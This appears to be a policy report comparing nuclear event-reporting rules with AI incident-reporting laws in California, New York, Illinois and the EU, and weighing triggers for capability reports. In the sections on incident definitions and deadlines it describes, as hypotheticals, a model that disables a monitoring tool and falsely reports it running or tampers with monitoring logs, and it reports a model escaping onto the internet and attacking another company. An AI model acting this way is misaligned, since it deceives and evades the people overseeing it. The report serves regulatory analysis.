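If the NRC discounts future savings at 7 percent a year, the expected net benefit falls to about $3.7 million, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between about $1.6 million and $6.1 million. The largest source of uncertainty is the number of calls that plants would otherwise make, followed by the cost of the industry's labour. If calls are now less frequent than their 2000–2022 average, the rule would save less than the NRC expects.

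The attention the cuts free up is a better argument for them than the money they save. In the paper accompanying the draft rule, NRC staff argued that the changes would help the agency focus its resources on events that require it to act promptly. Fewer reports would also free up attention in the control room, where a shift manager with four hours to phone in a report may still be dealing with the event.

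### What the calls are worth

The table omits the value of warnings that the NRC would no longer receive. The NRC counted the hours saved but treated the loss of safety as zero, because it concluded that the draft rule would not affect its ability to protect public health and safety.

The calls would be worth their cost if they lowered each reactor's yearly chance of an accident like Three Mile Island by about one in a million. The presidential commission on that accident put its probable cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more, which is about $4 billion to $8 billion in 2023 dollars. Dividing the $5,700 saving by those amounts gives between 0.7 and 1.4 in a million.

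That is a very small reduction, but the calls may still not achieve it. The comparison has to count only the safety that a prompt call adds beyond what the NRC's inspectors and written reports would provide anyway. A call about a news release on a spill that staff have already cleaned up probably adds none. A call about a major loss of emergency communications might add some, because the NRC could arrange another way to reach the plant before anyone needed it. A drafter can therefore learn little from the overall average about which calls to keep.

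#### Reports as a sign that reporting works

Routine calls also let the NRC see that a plant is still reporting, however minor the events. If calls arrive at random at an average rate of *n* a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−*n*). That chance is about 3 percent for a reactor averaging 3.6 calls a year and about 37 percent for one averaging 1.0.

At present, a reactor that made no calls for a year would be unusual enough for the NRC to ask why. After the cuts, more than a third of reactors could make no calls in any given year without anything being wrong. A reactor would have to make no calls for about three and a half years to be as unusual as one that makes none for a year now. These figures are rough, because plants differ and a single fault can set off several calls, but they show that cutting trivial reports makes under-reporting harder to detect.

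The NRC has other sources of information, including written reports and the inspectors at each plant, but an AI regulator might have few. If its rule covered only very large jumps in capability, it could hear nothing from a developer for two years and be unable to tell whether the developer had seen no such jumps or had failed to report them. A short periodic statement from each developer, even one reporting no jumps, would partly solve this problem.

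#### What inspectors and written reports would still pick up

Most of the non-emergency criteria that concern the state of the reactor require a written report as well as a call, so dropping the call would delay the information by up to two months. But news releases, contaminated patients and major losses of emergency capability require only a call. If the NRC drops any of these calls without replacing it, there will be no event report on that subject.

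Inspectors could still learn of such events, but the NRC does not accept a conversation with a resident inspector as a notification. If the agency relies on inspectors instead of reports, it will be accepting an arrangement it told licensees was inadequate. Anyone comparing the same problem across many plants would also have to search inspection records, which is harder than searching one database.

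The NRC expects only state and local governments to lose money. Some local governments require plants to tell them about the events in question, and these governments would bear some costs after the federal requirement ended. The NRC estimated the total loss at $328,000 and judged it too small to outweigh the benefits. That judgment is fair in financial terms, but it leaves out whether local officials would still hear about an event before residents started asking about it.

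#### Precursors of accidents

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, also uses reports of minor events to estimate how close plants have come to serious accidents. Analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that an event would have led to core damage if other equipment had failed or operators had made further mistakes. An event counts as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. For a fault that went undetected for some time, the analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

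An event can therefore rank high even if it hurt no one and released no radioactivity. The programme classed the corroded reactor lid found at Davis-Besse in 2002 as a significant precursor, although it had caused no injuries or release. A 1977 event at the same plant was a precursor to the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the same things happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and its core was not damaged. The event provided most of the information needed to prevent the later accident, though anyone judging it by its consequences could have called it minor.

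These cases are a strong argument for keeping detailed reports of events that ended well, but a weaker one for keeping the telephone calls. The programme works mainly from written reports, because analysts need to know what failed, for how long and what else was available, and a caller rarely knows all this within eight hours. News releases and failed sirens also have little bearing on whether a reactor's core overheats. The cuts in the draft rule would probably do the programme very little harm, but narrowing the criteria for written reports, as the NRC did in 2000, could mean that events analysts would have wanted to study go unreported.

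For AI, this suggests requiring written records of even fairly small capability jumps, but prompt notice of far fewer of them. The record of a modest, harmless jump could help a regulator recognise the pattern before a larger one, even if nobody outside the company needed to hear about it that day.

### The September 2026 proposal

The draft rule never took effect on its own. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency closed the project and merged it into a much larger one on the licensing, operation and decommissioning of reactors. The larger project is part of the NRC's response to Executive Order 14300. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development.

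The NRC announced the combined proposal on 11 September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), an article on the trade site ISSSource, lists ten main changes. Two bear directly on the rules described here. The NRC would "update" its requirements for reporting non-emergency events and "clarify and update" those for reporting defects and noncompliance. A third change would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The rest cover subjects such as earthquake design, control-room staffing and the money owners set aside for decommissioning.

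The NRC's summary of the package doesn't list the calls that would end. The six deletions and the $8.1 million saving come from the earlier draft, and the new proposal may make more, fewer or different cuts. The staff began by asking which notifications the agency still needed, but since the merger the reporting changes have been part of a programme whose stated goals include eliminating outdated requirements and giving the industry more flexibility.

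People had up to 30 days from publication to comment on the new package. In 1999, the NRC allowed 76 days for a proposal that dealt only with event reporting. The NRC also planned an online public meeting where staff would answer questions but not accept comments. A utility can assign a different specialist to each part of the package, but a small safety group or a state office may have one or two people to read all of it. The industry sent most of the comments on both the 1999 proposal and the 2018 petition, and a short deadline on a long document makes it more likely that the industry will do so again.

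The September proposal was not yet final in late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had just finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, but this was a different rule, on using test data from other government departments. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version of the proposal. In February, the NRC had expected to finish by 23 November 2026.

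If the NRC keeps to the March date, the final rule will come more than eight and a half years after the industry's petition. The original twelve telephone requirements took effect the day the NRC issued them in 1980. Regulators can evidently add a reporting duty quickly after an accident and then take many years to remove the parts that turn out to be useless. The drafter of an AI rule could reduce this problem by setting a date to review each trigger and requiring the agency to record in the meantime which reports it acted on. The NRC's draft analysis carefully estimates what the calls cost, but its summary of costs and benefits has no comparable figure for how often a call led the agency to act.

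The changes to defect reporting could matter more for safety than the changes to the calls. In 2016 the Commission abandoned its last attempt to revise Part 21, leaving unresolved whether an operator can satisfy that rule with an evaluation under the event rules that leads to no report. If the NRC clarifies that a separate Part 21 evaluation is required, operators will have to consider whether a broken part is likely to fail elsewhere. If it clarifies that an evaluation under the event rules is enough, the practice that the auditors criticised in 2011 will become clearly lawful.

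## Timed reporting duties that AI developers already have

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some matters by a deadline. None of these laws requires a report solely because a model's capabilities suddenly increase. A developer that finds an internal capability jump may still have to report to a government for another reason, for example because the model has deceived the developer or because a periodic summary is due.

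As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The legal website CounselStack still shows the original wording of the law's incident-reporting section.

New York enacted its law in late 2025, then replaced the text. The replacement became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with a similar law when its governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors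 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three states regulate frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Some duties apply only to large developers.

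### What counts as an incident in the three states

The states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
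- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

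If thieves copied an unreleased model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. California's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition that also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm. Suppose a developer asks an unreleased model to speed up its training code, and the model switches off a monitoring tool and reports that the tool is still running. The developer may have to report this if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An overnight jump in the same model's ability to do AI research would not count as an incident if the model did exactly as its developer asked.

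The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. That is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. But the exception is fairly narrow, and a developer could still have to report a model that deceived it during an ordinary programming test.

In the law's findings, the California Legislature states that reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models". New York's legislature made nearly the same finding. But the triggers they chose would mostly bring in reports after a capability had hurt someone, or after a model had used it against its developer.

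### Fifteen days or 72 hours

In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but SB 53 does not define "discovering." In New York, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois's deadline runs only from reasonable belief. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contained this deadline when it passed the Senate, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same deadline for the enacted law.

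Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model may have tampered with its monitoring logs. By 4 March they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that it did, and on 20 March a formal investigation confirms it. The report to Illinois is due on 7 March. In California it could be due on 16 March, 19 March or 4 April, depending on which of the three dates counts as discovery.

New York's two starting points could produce a deadline of 7 March or 23 March. The text joins them with "or" and does not state which one governs. A developer might argue that it can wait for the determination, but that reading would make the reasonable-belief clause almost redundant.

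Slow paperwork can delay the reporting deadline under the nuclear defect rule, but not under a rule whose deadline runs from when a company reasonably believes a reportable event has occurred. The second kind of rule still doesn't require anyone to investigate a strange result, so a company whose staff stop looking may never form that belief.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that risk. The authority can be the police or another public safety agency, so the office that handles AI reports may not receive the first report.

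The reports are short. California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Unlike a licensee event report, it does not have to give a cause or corrective action. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report, whereas a nuclear operator must keep the regulator informed as an event develops.

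New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including requirements to provide information after an incident. It might be able to use this power to require notice of capability jumps without a new statute, though a developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond what the legislature intended.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

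The states' other reporting duty applies even when no incident has occurred. A large frontier developer must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models inside the company, by default every three months. This is the closest that American law now comes to covering an unreleased model that a company is using for its own research.

A periodic summary is a weak substitute for a report of a capability jump. In California, a developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule, perhaps one summary every six months, and need only inform the state in writing. New York's office must agree to any other schedule, and the Illinois bill also provides for the agency's agreement.

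The developer also summarises the risks it has assessed rather than what its model can do. Faster AI research is not on the list of catastrophic risks, so a company might find that its model can now do most of a researcher's job, decide that this does not make weapons, crime or loss of control more likely, and leave the finding out of its summary.

The word "any" also leaves unclear what happens if a developer has made no assessment. The developer must still publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. But it decides how often to repeat the assessment, so it could file on time every quarter and have little new to report.

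### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", which is that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will.

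Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training is complete. This duty can give a government earlier warning than any other in force. The Commission learns that a powerful model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. Computing power is also a poor guide to sudden jumps, because a better training method could cause one without any more computation. Once a company has notified the Commission about a model, this provision does not require a second notice if that model's ability later jumps.

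The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that turns this into specific deadlines. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must send a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved:

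- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. This is much closer than anything in the American laws to the nuclear system of a quick call followed by a fuller written account. The code also covers stolen model weights, even if no one has been hurt yet.

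The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, suggests that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the Act if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might therefore argue that it had no duty to notify.

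### The duties side by side

| Law and trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | Can apply before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million | Only for deception by the model |
| New York, from January 2027: critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for deception by the model |
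| Illinois, from January 2027: critical safety incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for deception by the model |
| All three states: incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | Any appropriate authority | Exemptions name only the usual recipients | Same as for other incidents | Only for deception by the model |
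| All three states: assessment of risk from internal use | Periodic | Three months, or another schedule | Same state office or agency | Exempt from public-records requests | Same as for incidents | Yes |
| EU: model meets the systemic-risk condition | Condition met, or company learns that it will be | Two weeks at most | European Commission | Trade secrets protected, but the Commission must publish a list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
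| EU: serious incident | Under the code, when the company learns of its model's involvement | Under the code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Trade secrets protected | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only for security breaches, under the code |

New York's exemption for summaries of internal use appears to cite the wrong section. It covers assessments under section 1421 of the statute, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and a separate clause protects any report that the office passes to another government body.

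The American penalties have a larger gap, because every frontier developer must report incidents, but in all three states only large developers face the civil penalty for failing to do so. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million a year would be legally required to report but would not face this penalty.

The penalties are small for the biggest companies. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk $1 million in California, or 0.01 percent of its revenue, and up to $300 million under the European formula. New York's legislature originally passed much higher limits of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

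California and Illinois also protect some employees who raise concerns. In California, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can do so before anyone has been harmed. A safety tester who saw an alarming jump in capability could report it this way even if the company had no duty to. Anyone may report a nuclear defect to the NRC in confidence, but the California law might not cover an engineer on the training team.

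### The federal requirement that ended in 2025

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. These tests covered abilities such as helping with biological weapons and self-replication, so companies had to report what a model could do before it had harmed anyone.

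In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this a quarterly duty, covering relevant activities under way or planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Even if it had, a developer could have waited weeks to report a surprising result.

The Trump administration has since tried to limit state AI laws as well. According to IAPP, a later White House order set out plans to oppose them with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless Congress or a court intervenes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

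Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills in 2026 that would override state laws:

- In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* puts it. One safety group said that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
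- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.

Congress has not yet set a national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in place after November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could set a national standard.

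California and New York let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, which developers can then follow instead of the state's rules. New York would still receive copies of their reports. In Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and independent audits. If Congress barred the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers would not have to send these reports to any state or the federal government.

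### Proposals and company promises

The proposal closest to a timed report of a capability jump came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In an October 2024 essay for *Time*, they proposed that a leading company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company. The two men disagree about much else in AI policy, which suggests the idea could attract wider support.

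*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a central body to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies best able to prepare defences. The proposal is based on cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw often report it privately so that others can fix it before criminals use it. Nuclear event reports also go to a central office, but operators send them mainly so that the regulator can judge whether the plant is safe. A report about an AI model's hacking ability might instead be most useful to the people who run hospitals or power grids.

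*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment. It raises the concern that companies could automate their own research with models that outsiders know nothing about. Among other measures, it recommends that companies share selected information about their internal systems with governments and plan with them for emergencies.

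Some companies have voluntarily promised to report to governments. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither company set a deadline, and Google DeepMind's promise depends on its own view of whether its safeguards are adequate.

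Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and California can seek up to $1 million if it does not. Breaking a promise in the framework to tell the government about a dangerous capability could therefore be a violation. But the developer may remove the promise if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The possible penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less.

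None of the three state laws uses nuclear reporting as a template. The word "nuclear" appears in their safety provisions only in the list of weapons that an AI model might help someone build.

### The case against mandatory reports

The Trump administration's main objection is that these duties slow American companies. When the White House replaced Biden's policy in January 2025, it said the old order had created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. In its order on state laws, it objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said start-ups would find compliance especially hard.

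The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers has some force for AI law as a whole, but much less for incident reports. The three states use nearly the same definition, and a developer would meet the usual deadline in each by reporting to all their offices within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. Few start-ups would face the burden, because few can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The burden would grow if other states chose different triggers, which they might do for capability jumps because these are hard to define.

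Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act. He was objecting to the code as a whole, not specifically to its incident deadlines. Those deadlines are more certain than the Act's, because a company can plan for "five days" more easily than for "without undue delay".

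Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* raises a more practical doubt about whether California's emergency office will know what to do with a report of a deceptive model, and whether the attorney general's staff will have the technical expertise they need. The NRC can judge a call from a reactor because it employs people who understand reactors. An emergency office that receives a three-sentence statement about tampered monitoring logs may be able to do little more than file it. New York and Illinois at least charge large developers for the cost of running the states' schemes, and that money could pay for specialists.

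Leaked reports could also do harm, since a description of how a model helps with a weapon might be useful to an attacker. The California Legislature gave this as a reason for keeping the reports out of public records. Confidentiality addresses much of this concern, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency acts on the reports.

Some people who do not want heavy regulation also support disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. By the same reasoning, a legislature might do better to require prompt notice of surprising results than to predict which results will matter.

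### Reports filed so far

California has had a reporting system for most of a year but has published no figures from it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the official page for submitting reports, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no count of either. Large developers on the default schedule should each have sent about three summaries by now.

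The emergency office's first official statistics are due on 1 January 2027, in an anonymised report to the legislature and governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, showed no report filed as of August. The public cannot request the underlying reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed.

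A low number of incidents in January would be as hard to interpret as the fall in nuclear defect reports, and the triggers might have missed what happened. The number of internal-use summaries would at least show which companies were filing on schedule, but the law requires the annual report to cover only incidents. Any penalty should be easier to trace, since the attorney general has to sue to collect one. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028, and the Illinois bill set a January 2029 deadline for that state's first report.

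## Choosing the event that triggers a capability report

No law yet makes a capability jump reportable in its own right, so anyone drafting such a duty has to choose the event that triggers it. A report could be due when a model crosses a threshold in its developer's safety framework, when its test scores rise faster than the trend, when AI measurably speeds up the developer's research, when staff start using the model inside the company, or when a training run exceeds a set amount of computing power.

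The nuclear rules suggest a way to sort the possible triggers for a capability report, since some of their criteria depend on observable actions, such as a diesel generator starting, and others on judgement. Computing power and internal deployment are closer to the observable kind, while safety thresholds and research speed-ups depend on judgement. A test score is like an instrument reading, which anyone can see but staff still have to interpret.

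| Trigger | Kind of trigger | When it takes effect | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in a safety framework | Judgement | After testing and internal review | Put off the conclusion, or rewrite the threshold |
| Test scores above trend | Reading that needs interpretation | When results come in | Test less, or forecast high scores |
| Speed-up of AI research | Judgement | Months after the speed-up begins | Credit the gain to more staff or more computers |
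| Start of internal deployment | Observable action | On first use | Call the use "testing" |
| Computing power | Observable action | Before training ends | Train more efficiently |

### Thresholds the companies have set for themselves

A rule could require a report when a model crosses one of its developer's own thresholds, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. The drafter would then not have to invent definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) already contain definitions for automated AI research. Each company has one test for AI that could replace its researchers and another for AI that speeds up progress.

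| Company | AI that could replace researchers | AI that speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | "Double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
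| Google | Models can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Suppose AI tripled the speed of research at all three companies. Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would not have met its fivefold measure, and Google would have to decide whether a threefold increase counted as "substantially". The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares with 2024, while Anthropic compares with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help.

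OpenAI calls its speed measure a lagging indicator. Its example is a new model generation in four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it crossed the threshold. The other half of the definition could apply sooner, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report.

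OpenAI has a lower threshold, "High", for a model whose effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Using that threshold would trigger a report much earlier. Anthropic also acknowledges that adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure may make sense.

#### Deciding that a model has crossed

Whether an event triggers a report can depend heavily on who decides and on the wording they apply. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without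 human help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another person quoted in the article thought the model might have to exploit a more severe kind of flaw.

The second case concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It had reached this conclusion "last night", based on tests from the previous few days. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 25 days later.

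The public heard almost at once because OpenAI acted when it could not rule the ability out. The NRC's 1983 advice to report in doubtful cases would lead to the same result. Under its 2024 guidance, however, the reporting period for some conditions starts only when an evaluation confirms the problem. A capability rule with that wording could have delayed the first notice about Astra until September.

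The Astra case also shows why a company might not want to reach a conclusion. OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of tasks were still on hold and that the company's security work had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI made its announcement anyway, but if a report is due at the same time as an expensive pause, managers have a strong reason to ask for one more round of tests. A drafter could weaken that incentive by making the report due at a lower capability level than the pause.

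Google already sets lower levels of this kind, called "alert thresholds", slightly below its critical levels so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the threshold. That is reasonable for internal planning, but it would be a large loophole in a legal duty. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

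Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in the May version it revised its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Revisions may well improve a threshold, but a law that refers to "the developer's threshold" has to specify which version applies. A simple choice would be the version in force when the training run began.

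### Computing power and pretraining loss

Existing laws in three US states and the EU use computing power to decide which models they cover. Computing power is easy to observe, because developers must reserve machines before a large training run, but it has become a very weak sign of what a model can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations in a training run, and in many cases far less. A report triggered at 10^26, the figure in the state laws, would have missed some of the strongest models in the world.

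Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The threshold works better for deciding which companies a rule covers than for deciding when a company must report.

Pretraining loss is a more informative measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text during its initial training, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to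 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

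People outside OpenAI could not see this acceleration until nine months after it began. It is the clearest recent example of the kind of change a reporting rule might cover. But the February date comes from fitting a line to later data, and staff looking at one or two good results that month could not have been sure the trend had changed. A routine quarterly figure would probably have revealed it by the summer without anyone having to declare a jump.

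The main weakness of loss is that it ignores what happens next. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly improve its problem-solving. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces some of his figures, which set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's internal capability index:

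| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger based on loss would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o1 and o3, which both scored higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan warned that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The warning applies less to a duty to report, because a company that has to send a notice can keep training.

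### A measured speed-up of AI research

If the main worry is that AI will start to improve itself quickly, the speed of research seems the most direct thing to measure. Companies have some of this data. In September 2026, OpenAI said its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

That figure does not mean OpenAI's research runs three or four times as fast. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research project's time, and running experiments and discussing the results takes the other 60 percent. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 64 percent as long as before, so it runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

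Staff would also have to work out what caused a speed-up. Anthropic's threshold applies only if automation is a plausible cause of much of the gain, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. A company that hires people and buys chips every month will always have another possible explanation. It also needs several months of results to measure a rate, so its first report would be late.

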